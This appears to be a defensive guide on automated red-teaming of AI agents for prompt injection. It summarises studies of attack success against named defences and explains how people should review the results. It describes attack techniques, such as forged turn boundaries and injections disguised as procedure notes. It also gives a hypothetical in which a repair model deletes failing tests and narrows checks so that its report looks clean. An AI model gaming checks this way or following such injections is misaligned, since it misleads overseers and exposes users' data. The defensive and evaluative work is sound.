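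The study shows that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a safer model, but not that a larger collection is harmful. PIPETTE-Red collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen) and produced the most robust model in every row of the results table.

He, Wang and colleagues think variety explains the difference. They had a language model describe how each successful attack diverts the agent, ignoring names and other details of the task. A program then reduced the descriptions to a "dictionary" of up to 32 recurring strategies, and a second model rated from 0 to 1 how fully those strategies explained attacks from another source. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages, while PIPETTE-Red's eventually reached about 0.60.

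PIPETTE-Red gets there with an extra reward for new strategies. If $s$ is 1 when an attack works and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is how fully the current dictionary explains it, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-E).$$

A reworded copy of an old trick has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost no bonus. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon loses its bonus. This bonus avoids the problem with RL-Hammer's diversity rewards, which the attacker could satisfy by changing capitalization.

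He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the rating model with human labels or shown that poor variety is the only cause of the gap. The collections also differ in size and sampling. Damianakis and Psounis cite jailbreak research that controlled for the size of the training set and found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the training attacks covered more skills. They also cite ReTA, a 2026 defence against prompt injection. When its developers added attacks that clustered on two templates to the training data, the success rate of an unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Like PIPETTE, ReTA rewards attacks that known strategies explain poorly. The two results therefore support the same remedy, but both come from people who were proposing it.

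Repetition also matters to an operator who doesn't train models. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker from Google that chooses what harm to cause, how to phrase the injection and where to put it. Each working combination of the three counts as one vulnerability. A version that refined promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of its tests but found only 24 vulnerabilities. A version that looked for new combinations succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Together, the two succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities, though the combined search may also have run more tests.

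The refining version was inevitably narrow because it could use only the candidates from an initial survey of the agent. Still, an operator choosing between the two by success rate would have picked it, although it found fewer than a third as many weaknesses as the other. Success rate can also mislead when comparing defences. In the ASPIRE tests, the classifier PIGuard lowered the success rate more than MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request, but MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard).

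In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, a Help Net Security article on the PIPETTE study, Zorz (2026) suggests asking any vendor that says it tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks how many of them were really the same attack. An operator can answer this only by recording the technique behind each success.

### Techniques that get too few attempts

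Rewarding variety helps only if the search tries each technique enough to find out whether it works. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash tests, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, suggest that a general search may not. An attacker restricted to forging the boundaries between turns broke 64% of the scenarios, while a general attacker broke only 40% with 150 attempts in each.

In at least 24% of the scenarios, forged turns worked where the general search had found nothing. The general search therefore missed at least three-eighths of the scenarios that forged turns could break, probably because it spread its 150 attempts over many ideas and dropped this one after a few failures.

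The result covers one model and one technique, presumably one the testers expected to work well. An attacker restricted to a poor technique would have been weaker. Still, it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for each technique, as AUTOPI's sweep does, instead of allocating all of it based on early results.

Standard benchmarks won't make up for what self-generated attacks miss. Damianakis and Psounis sort attack techniques into six classes and report that the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate defences contain only two to four of them. Forged structure, disguised text and social pressure were much more common in people's attacks on live defences than they are in curated collections.

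Training a model on attacks that leave out one route can also make it more vulnerable through that route. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in. If the email assistant's operator tested only attacks in incoming mail, they could miss a similar effect when a user pastes a stranger's message into a request.

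Even a systematic sweep can miss attacks that combine techniques. AUTOPI uses one sub-technique per injection, whereas the median hand-written template in Damianakis and Psounis's earlier study combined three techniques. The 34 techniques form 561 pairs, so trying each pair once takes about as many attempts as a full AUTOPI run. They also form 5,984 combinations of three, too many to try in every scenario.

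Self-generated attacks can also miss a weakness by using the right technique badly. Splitting the request into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion never succeeded in AUTOPI's full sweep, but each worked for at least one rival attacker. The sweep stops at its first success, so it may not have reached good versions of them. An operator would have been wrong to record any of the three as "tested, no weakness found".

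Some harmful actions are hard for any attacker to reach. ASPIRE got injections to work from all 27 places where its test agents read untrusted content, but it triggered only 52 of the 90 tools that could change something. He, Mitra and colleagues attribute this to actions that require several earlier steps. The other 38 tools may have gone untriggered only because no attack got far enough to test them. In the email assistant, sharing a file through a link could be such an action if the assistant has to create the link before sending it.

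### Attackers from the same family as the target

Using the same model as attacker and target, or two models from the same developer, is convenient, but they may have learned much the same things from much the same text. If neither model would write a certain kind of sentence as an instruction, the attacker will never produce it, even though the target might follow it. The similarity could also help, because an attacker model may naturally write the kind of text that persuades similar models.

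There is little evidence on what self-generated attacks miss, and most of it is indirect. Some comes from the ASPIRE experiments, in which He, Mitra and colleagues ran several attacker models against two targets, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to show that their method works with different models. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the attackers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A ReAct agent plans and acts in a single loop, while a planner–executor agent separates planning from acting.

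| Agent and benchmark | Gemini attacks Gemini | DeepSeek attacks Gemini | Gemini attacks DeepSeek | DeepSeek attacks DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, AgentDojo | 26.5 | 23.9 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| ReAct, AgentDyn | 42.3 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 28.0 |
| Planner–executor, AgentDojo | 24.7 | 23.8 | 48.1 | 54.8 |
| Planner–executor, AgentDyn | 32.2 | 28.3 | 41.3 | 39.0 |

Some attackers are stronger than others and some targets weaker, so the raw rates don't answer the question. Let $S(a,t)$ be the success rate of attacker $a$ on target $t$, with $G$ for Gemini and $D$ for DeepSeek. The quantity

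$$H = [S(G,G)-S(D,G)] + [S(D,D)-S(G,D)]$$

cancels out the general strength of each attacker and the general weakness of each target. It is positive if attackers do better against their own family and negative if they do worse. In the four rows it comes to 7.3, 2.8, 7.6 and 1.6 points, which suggests a small advantage for attackers of the same family.

A comparison with another attacker in the same experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna, suggests the opposite. DeepSeek beat Luna in three of the four settings when the target was Gemini, but lost to it in three of the four when the target was DeepSeek itself. He, Mitra and colleagues give no error margins for these small differences, and each attacker chose its own tests. The data therefore show no consistent advantage or handicap for a model attacking itself.

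Success rates also don't measure blind spots. An attacker could do well against a model from its own family without ever trying a technique that would work on both. A direct test would give attackers from different families the same targets, scenarios and budget, then compare which techniques each one failed to find. The tests of pooled attackers by Jain and colleagues came closest, but the pool had three times the budget of any single attacker.

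In the PIPETTE results, the searches that tested the hardened Qwen models used other Qwen models as attacker and judge, so they could have overstated robustness by missing anything that the whole family misses. The attacker came from a different family in the tests of hardened Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, where the best search broke 2.5% and 10% of the 40 tasks, compared with 5% on the larger of the Qwen models. These rates don't show that sharing a family made the attacks more or less successful.

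An operator with two attackers can estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses in the email assistant, the other finds 10, and six are the same. Together they have found 16. If the two searches were independent, the usual estimate of the total, borrowed from methods for counting wild animals, would be

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20,$$

which leaves four undiscovered. But if the attackers share blind spots, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low. Using attackers from different developers makes the assumption more reasonable, and so does giving them techniques that people have published.

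### Refusals and weak attackers

He, Wang and colleagues report that attacker models with safety training often refuse to write injections, so they ran their searches with public versions of two Qwen models that had been modified not to refuse.

If the test program counts the attacker model's refusals as failed attacks, the email assistant looks safer than it is. Suppose the attacker model refuses 60 of its 100 attempts in a scenario. If each real attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the remaining 40 have a 33% chance of finding the weakness, compared with 63% for all 100. The attacker model probably also refuses some techniques more often than others. It might refuse to write an openly malicious order but write a polite note about company procedure, which would leave whole attack families untested. The program should count refusals separately for each technique and send refused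 requests to a model that will write them.

A lack of skill in the attacker model is harder to detect. On AgentDojo, ASPIRE's attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 52.4% of tests when the same model was the attacker, but in only 24–27% with each of three other attacker models. On AgentDyn, the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a higher success rate than Gemini 3.7 Flash (42.3% against 37.8%), but its successes were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm, which the success rate alone doesn't show. On a scale where 1 means that all kinds of harm appear equally often, the smaller model scored 0.59 and the larger one 0.90.

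The attacker doesn't have to be as capable as the target. In the PIPETTE tests, a genetic search using an attacker model with only 4 billion parameters broke the undefended GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of the 40 tasks and Qwen3.6-27B in 70%. After PIPETTE's training, the rates fell to 10% and 5%. Tests with the same small attacker don't show how often a stronger one would succeed, and He, Wang and colleagues say a larger budget might raise the rates.

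Training the attacker on broader data can also change the result of a red-teaming test. Yin and colleagues raised PISmith's success rate per attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B from 87% to 99% by training it on more varied data. The target was the same, so the attacker's narrow training partly explains its earlier failures.

Attackers also go out of date. In He, Mitra and colleagues' reproduction, an earlier attacker, VeriGrey, broke an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 67.8% of AgentDojo cases, by a slightly different measure of success. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash it never exceeded 0.7%, while ASPIRE succeeded in about half of its tests. The comparison favours ASPIRE, which could choose both the harm and the user's request, while VeriGrey was limited to the benchmark's fixed tasks. But an operator who had kept using VeriGrey would have seen almost no successful attacks on an agent that ASPIRE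 could still break.

The best safeguard is to test whether the attacker can find a known weakness. The email assistant's operator can restore an old one in a test copy, for example by using the classifier from before the company-procedure fix, and run the usual search without telling the attacker model what has changed. If the search misses the restored weakness, its failure to find new ones is little evidence that there are none.

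### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of false assurance. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had found attack success rates close to zero, usually against fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose searches with small budgets.

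Nasr and colleagues had four attack methods: optimisation using the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model proposes the changes, and a public contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

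| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the boundaries of the text, or repeat the user's request after it | over 95% for each |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | over 90% for each |
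| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Attacks succeeded far less often in the earlier tests. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and the reported rate against Meta-SecAlign was 2%. The classifiers are the defences most like the email assistant's sanitiser. The search used each classifier's confidence score as feedback, and many of the attacks that succeeded looked like ordinary notes about work procedures. A classifier could not have flagged those without also blocking a lot of legitimate text.

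The genetic search in the PIPETTE tests uses the same method, but with a 4-billion-parameter attacker it broke a version of Meta-SecAlign in only 12.5% of its 40 tasks. The tasks and budgets differ, so the attacker's skill alone can't account for the gap between 12.5% and 96%. Even so, the gap shows that a success rate against a named defence means little without a description of the attacker.

People did even better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of cases on a selected subset of scenarios and defences, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them. There were hundreds of participants and only one search, so this doesn't mean that a typical tester does better than the search. GPT-Red later did better than the average human contestant in a different challenge, but only in scenarios that people had already designed.

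Two replies to this study have merit. First, Nasr and colleagues, who later published it at the USENIX Security conference, tested each defence separately rather than as part of a complete product, and they still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Second, some targets are now much harder to break, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 in the AUTOPI tests, though Damianakis and Psounis note that the attackers and budgets differ from those of the earlier study.

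They also exclude designs such as CaMeL, which writes a plan from the user's request before any model reads untrusted text. Rewording an injection can't defeat this separation, but the separation restricts what the agent can do. He, Wang and colleagues found that with CaMeL on Qwen3-4B, 1.7% of fixed attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 37% of user tasks under attack, compared with 44% without a defence.

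### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which a larger crowd attacked commercial models. Its 41 scenarios involved office tools, coding and computer use. Each participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. A successful attack had to trigger a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. A program checked the action in most cases, and a judge read the reply.

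The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, unlike a stranger emailing the assistant. But they also had limited time and effort, which lowers the estimate. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted reworded attacks again.

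In the contest, some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Participants could copy what had worked on one model and try it on another, which inflates this figure. The result still suggests that an attacker model from a different family may share some of the target's weaknesses, so changing families isn't a complete solution.

These figures are for models from late 2025, and the organisers planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, they ran further rounds through August 2026, followed by a three-week bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them. Operators should learn more from the bounty, because it tests the complete system an attacker would face.

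### What a clean run supports

Suppose that in the email assistant's weekly search, two attacker models each make 100 attempts in 20 scenarios, and the planted secret never leaks. The operator can say that these attackers, with this budget and feedback, failed against this version of the assistant. If the 20 scenarios are a fair sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that either attacker would break is about 14%.

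That bound applies only to attacks of the kind the attacker models write. Let $b$ be the bound for those attacks and $u$ the share of a real attacker's emails that use techniques the test never tried. The real attacker's success rate could then be as high as

$$(1-u)\,b + u.$$

Suppose a much larger test, with independent attempts, had brought $b$ down to 1%. If a fifth of the real emails used untested techniques, the formula would still allow a success rate of 20.8%. More attempts of the same kind reduce $b$ but don't change $u$, and the operator cannot measure $u$ from its own tests.

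How much a clean run should reassure anyone also depends on how often the search finds weaknesses that exist. If $\pi$ is the probability of a serious weakness before the test and $d$ is the chance that the search would find it, the probability after a clean run is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time in cases where people always succeeded, which gives a rough value for $d$, the chance that a run finds a weakness that exists. At that value, an operator who thought a weakness 90% likely should still think it 74% likely after a run that finds nothing. With a $d$ of 95%, the figure would fall to 31%. Repeating the same search the next week helps less than this formula would suggest, because an attacker model that left out a technique once will probably leave it out again.

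The operator can estimate $d$ by restoring ten old weaknesses, one at a time, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate will probably be too high for unfamiliar weaknesses, since the operator's attackers originally found many of the old ones.

A clean run can support a decision to release a new version, particularly if the same attackers broke the previous one, but not a claim that the assistant is secure or that its sanitiser stops prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A defensible statement would say that the planted secret didn't leak under the tested conditions. It would also give the dates and versions, the attacker models, the number of attempts excluding refusals, the techniques and tools the search reached, and the result of the restored-weakness test.

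## How people should review the results

Programs can attack the email assistant, score the attempts and propose fixes unattended. People still have to decide whether an attack scored as successful really worked, how serious it is, whether a fix is acceptable, whether the tests still match the threat, and whether to release the new version.

A success check applies a rule, and only someone who knows the rule's purpose can notice when it gives the wrong result. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of penetration testing with language models, describes a test program that reported a large number of jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Severity depends on facts outside the transcript, such as who would be harmed if the salaries became public. Fixes involve trade-offs. The stricter recipient check stopped every variant of the company-procedure email but also blocked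 a transfer the user wanted, and the company can't decide from a success rate how much legitimate work to give up.

Tests go out of date when the assistant gains a tool or attackers find a new way to attack it. After every such change, and otherwise about once a month, someone should compare the test scenarios with what the assistant can do and with attacks reported elsewhere, including by outside testers. A program can block a release under rules written in advance, but a named person should approve each release, because someone has to answer for the remaining risks.

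### One week of results

In an invented example, the weekly search makes 4,000 attempts, and the success checks record 60 as successes and the rest as failures. The nightly replays add thousands of runs, but from these the reviewer needs to look only at the stored attacks and harmless twins whose results have changed.

A program groups the 60 successes by technique and the reviewer corrects the groups, which leaves six families. Rewordings of the company-procedure email make up 38 of the 60. The reviewer reads at least one full transcript from each family, from the raw email to the final state of the dummy mail server and file store. Reading only the assistant's reply isn't enough, because a reply that seems to comply doesn't establish that the action took place, and an action may leave no sign in the reply, as *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, points out. For long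 runs, the tool in *Transect* (2026) turns a transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links back to the transcript. The reviewer should follow the links for any step that affects the verdict.

A reviewer needs to check every severe case individually, even if it looks like the rest of its family. One of the 38 rewordings might have leaked the spreadsheet through a shared link, which would need a different fix. The reviewer confirms that the planted secret was leaked, that a stranger could have sent the email, and that the attack works again when replayed.

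To find successes that the checks missed, the reviewer also draws a random sample of the 3,940 failures. The calculation is the same as for repeated runs of one attack. Ruling out, with 95% confidence, that 1% or more of these failures were really successes takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so the reviewer has to read 299 transcripts and find no missed success. A plan that tolerates one miss needs 473. The operator should choose the plan before anyone starts reading, because extending the sample after an unwelcome result weakens the guarantee.

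If 1% of the 3,940 recorded failures were actually successes, the checks would have missed 39 successes. If 45 of the 60 recorded successes are real, those 39 would be almost half of all the real ones. Reviewers can use the stage records to narrow the search for missed successes. Suppose that only 340 of the failed emails still contained the hostile request when they reached the agent's model. Reading all 340 takes little longer than reading the random sample and covers most of the places where a missed success could be. Reviewers can then read a smaller random sample of the other 3,600 to check whether the stage records are right.

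Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, also suggest picking out suspicious transcripts, such as those with tool errors or results close to the threshold. The guide's contributors include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR. Hand-picked transcripts are a good way to find faults, but they don't belong in the estimate of the miss rate because they aren't a random sample.

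Published audits show why reviewers need to read both successes and failures. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), reviewers checked equal proportions of recorded successes and failures in attacks on agents, and every mistake they found was a false success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports mostly the opposite error in an automated evaluator of jailbreaks. The evaluator disagreed with the first human labels in 84 cases, of which 74 were successful jailbreaks it had apparently missed and ten were apparent false alarms.

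### Comparing two reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes too. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, people relabelled the 84 disputed responses without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the first label. They confirmed 58 of the 74 misses and eight of the ten false alarms. The first human label was probably wrong in the other 18 cases, about a fifth of the disputed responses. The second pass covered only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal cases where the evaluator and the first person had made the same mistake.

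For this reason, two people should label some of the same cases independently. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a study of attacks that lie dormant in an agent until something triggers them, provides a real example. Two annotators read the same 100 transcripts and decided whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers locked both sets of labels before comparing them. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* gives these counts:

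| | Annotator 2: success | Annotator 2: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: success | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| Annotator 1: failure | 2 | 66 | 68 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

The annotators agreed on 97 of the 100 cases, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.97. Some of that would happen by chance. If each had assigned the same number of successes at random, the expected agreement would be

$$p_e = 0.32 \times 0.33 + 0.68 \times 0.67 \approx 0.561.$$

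Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.97-0.561}{1-0.561} \approx 0.93.$$

The same annotators judged whether the rules for scoring each case were correct. They again agreed on 97%, but kappa was only 0.84, which implies they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. Chance agreement is high when nearly all cases belong in one category, because even two careless reviewers will then agree most of the time.

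Kappa becomes hard to interpret when successes are very rare. Suppose two reviewers read 300 recorded failures and each finds one missed success, but not the same one. They agree on 298 cases, or 99.3%, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Both disputed cases deserve attention, but the low kappa doesn't mean that the reviewers were guessing about the other 298. The operator should keep the full table of counts as well as kappa.

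The sample for double labelling needs enough cases of each kind. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark of agent security in communities, used a sample of 192 trials from across test suites, attack families and automated verdicts. Two annotators reviewed the trials without seeing the automated verdicts, and resolved disagreements using a rubric fixed beforehand.

Disagreements between reviewers are useful because they show where the definition of a successful attack is unclear. Suppose an attacker plants a false claim about a supplier in an email, and the assistant's summary repeats the claim but attributes it to the sender. One reviewer might call that a successful attack and the other a faithful summary. They need to agree on a rule, write it into the judge's instructions and add the case as an example. Similarly, when Dubois and colleagues found that some agents had abandoned their task by claiming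 it was unsolvable, they added this behaviour to their refusal scanner's definition of an indirect refusal.

A reviewer may also find a leak that the automated check can't detect, such as the secret encoded in a web address. The engineer then extends the check and reruns it on stored transcripts from earlier weeks. Without the rerun, the attack success rate would appear to rise in the week the check changed, even if the assistant hadn't. The revised check also needs a new sample of labelled cases, because Dubois and colleagues warn against overfitting to the cases that prompted the revision. They recommend validating the whole set-up again whenever the judge's model changes.

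### Reviewers who follow the automated verdict

People who see a model's answer first tend to move towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed this anchoring in crowdworkers who labelled data with suggestions from a language model. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and the study did not settle whether experts would resist better, so the effect may be smaller for an engineer checking whether a file left the company. Anchoring is more worrying when someone reviews the summary about the supplier, which is a matter of judgement. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls passive agreement the "rubber-stamp effect" and links it to fatigue and repetition, both of which are likely by the two-hundredth transcript.

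Earlier results can also influence a second model used as the reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

The simplest remedy is to hide the check's verdict until the reviewer has labelled the case. A program mixes recorded successes and failures in one queue. After labelling a case, the reviewer can see the verdict and the judge's explanation and may change the label, giving a reason. The program keeps both labels. This second look is worthwhile because earlier information is sometimes right. *Grounded but Not Immune* warns that telling a judge to ignore all of it can also remove helpful corrections.

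In some tasks, such as approving a weekly report, the reviewer has to see the automated verdicts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends planting wrong verdicts among them and rewarding people who find them. Ten planted errors make a reasonable test, since a reviewer who overlooks 30% of errors would find all ten only about 3% of the time. The program has to remove the planted errors before calculating any results.

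### Rating severity

A severity rating determines who must look at a finding and how soon. One workable scale for the email assistant starts with the harm the action would do:

| Starting level | Harm |
|---|---|
| Critical | Confidential data leaves the company, money moves, or an attacker gains lasting control of the assistant |
| High | The assistant deletes files or sends false messages in the user's name |
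| Medium | The user receives a false or misleading summary |
| Low | The summary fails or leaves out unimportant mail |

The rating then drops if the attack is hard to carry out or rarely works, though never below "low":

| Factor | No change | One level lower | Two levels lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Can send the user an email | Must know a private detail or reply within an existing thread | Must control an employee's account |
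| Reliability in replays | 1% or more, or not yet measured well enough | Under 1% | not used |

The company-procedure email starts with a critical rating and keeps it because any stranger could send it and it worked in 13 of 20 replays. An attack that steals the same file but requires a colleague's account drops to a medium rating.

An attack's reliability should count for little in its rating, because an attacker can easily send the same email to hundreds of people. An attack that succeeds once and then fails in 20 replays should keep its full rating for now, because 20 runs are too few to show that its success rate is below 1%.

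If a later layer of defence stopped the harm, the reviewer should rate the attack as if that layer were missing and record which layer stopped it. The finding is less urgent while the layer works, but the record becomes important when somebody proposes to loosen it, for instance by letting the assistant write to any address that appears in a message.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and another company might reasonably consider a false summary worse than a deleted file. Using the same scale across reviewers and from week to week matters more than the exact thresholds. To test this consistency, two reviewers can rate some findings independently, as they do with successes and failures.

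### Hazards of the review itself

An engineer with 60 successful attacks may want a language model to summarise them. That model would read 60 emails selected because they made a model follow instructions, and one of them could make it leave a severe case out of the summary. Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, even without an attack. They recommend clearly marking where the transcript starts and ends, and stating that the model's job is to grade. This helps with accidental confusion but offers little protection against an attacker, since adaptive attacks beat Spotlighting, which also marks the limits of untrusted text.

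To limit the damage an attack in a transcript can do, the summarising model has no tools or network access, handles one transcript per session so that one can't affect the summary of another, and fills in a fixed set of fields. A separate program counts the findings and raises alerts for severe cases directly from the success check, so a misleading summary can't suppress those alerts. The operator should keep the attacks out of any code repository that a coding assistant can read. Reviewers should view stored emails as plain text, because opening one normally might load remote images or make links clickable.

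The collection of working injections is also valuable to real attackers. In the Tensor Trust game, players readily reused attacks that had beaten them. The operator can encrypt the attack texts, log every time someone opens one, and refer to attacks in repair tickets only by record number and family. Hosted attacker models and judges also receive these texts. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC lists information leakage and data retention among the risks of using AI this way. The NCSC also advises users of hosted models to consider where the models run and which laws apply there. The same points apply to stored injections.

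Publishing results can also help attackers. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an attack agent from the security firm Dreadnode, which made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. Dreadnode's paper printed harmful outputs word for word, including code for loading malware and steps for chemical synthesis. Its co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda confirmed that he hadn't coordinated disclosure with Meta beforehand. If the email assistant's weakness lies in a provider's model, other companies that use the model probably have it too, so the operator should tell the provider privately and leave the attack text out of any public report.

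Automatic repairs can hide failures by changing the tests. Suppose a model can edit both the sanitiser and the tests, and is told to make every test pass. It lowers the classifier's threshold, which stops the remaining attacks but makes six of the 80 harmless twins fail. It then removes those six as unreliable. The report shows no successful attacks and a perfect score on the other 74 twins, while the assistant now blocks much of the finance department's mail. The model could also narrow the success check so that a leak through a shared link no longer counts. Either change could go unnoticed for months, because every later run would use the altered test.

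Gavish writes that Google's separate training and validation sets could later support fully automated model refresh. An operator moving toward full automation needs to separate permissions as well as data. The model that proposes a fix should have no write access to the attacks, the twins, the success check or the held-out set. A person who didn't write the fix should review the exact change and its results, and any change to the tests needs separate approval. The report should always show how many attacks and twins ran, so that reviewers would notice if six were missing. Keeping the previous version ready lets the operator undo a bad repair quickly.

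A temporary block against an urgent attack can go live before this review if a person has already approved that kind of block. The block should expire after a few days unless someone renews it.

### What NIST, OWASP and the NCSC advise

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends that evaluators use AI tools to cover more when reading transcripts, and refers them to the guide by Dubois and colleagues.

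That guide is the most specific about what people should do. It recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building any scanner, keeping human raters unaware of the scanner's output where possible, and sampling cases the scanner didn't flag. It leaves the right sample size open, but in its own example the researchers labelled 25% of the data.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* from OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation for software security, describes automated tools as "supported by human expertise to address nuanced issues" and calls for a team from several disciplines. A newer, more practical manual has eight phases and was open for public comment in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, it includes a consistent severity scale, reporting of false-positive rates, and reuse of successful attacks as regression tests.

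The NCSC's advice is more about who is responsible for an agent than how to read test results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an organisation should decide before deployment who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. An agent whose actions people can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". This advice accompanied the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC helped to write.

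The NCSC recommends that both AI and people review software weaknesses found by AI. In August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, it added interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to model threats and document the "red lines" an agent must not cross.

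These recommendations are compatible, so the email assistant's operator could use the guide from Dubois and colleagues for sampling and labelling, OWASP's material for organising the tests and reporting severity, and the NCSC's questions for assigning each decision to a named person.

### Reviewing less as volume grows

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that manual review is often impractical at the volume of automated red-teaming. Reviewers can read a random sample instead, because its precision depends mainly on its size, not on the share of the total it covers. Reading 299 failures supports the same 1% bound whether the attacker model made 4,000 attempts or 400,000. In *VulValidate* (2026), for example, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.0 audited 35,849 software functions that earlier datasets had labelled as vulnerable, and two experts each reviewed 581 of the cases, or 1.6%, without seeing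 the agent's decisions.

Reading 299 transcripts at two minutes each takes about ten hours. A reviewer who tries to read 2,000 will probably end up approving whatever the program reported, so a smaller sample read carefully may be more informative.

At a constant miss rate, the number of missed attacks grows with the volume. If 1 per cent of 400,000 recorded failures were really successes, reviewers would miss 4,000 successful attacks, and any one of them could expose the salary spreadsheet. Random samples also tend to miss rare techniques. If only five of the 3,940 failures were missed successes from a new family, a sample of 299 would have about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Dheekonda, who helped build Dreadnode's agent, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at novel chains of exploits and at attack surfaces with little history. An automated check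 is most likely to misclassify findings of these kinds.

Reviewers can best save effort on repeated successful attacks. Once a reviewer has confirmed the company-procedure family and a program has confirmed the planted secret in the other 37 cases, reviewers need to read only those of the 37 that are severe in a new way or used a different route. This relaxes the rule that every severe case needs a full reading, but only for copies of a weakness already at the top of the repair list. New families, unexplained changes and the random sample of failures should still get as much attention as before. The operator should have reviewers read more cases again if they miss planted errors, disagree more often or start using a new judge.

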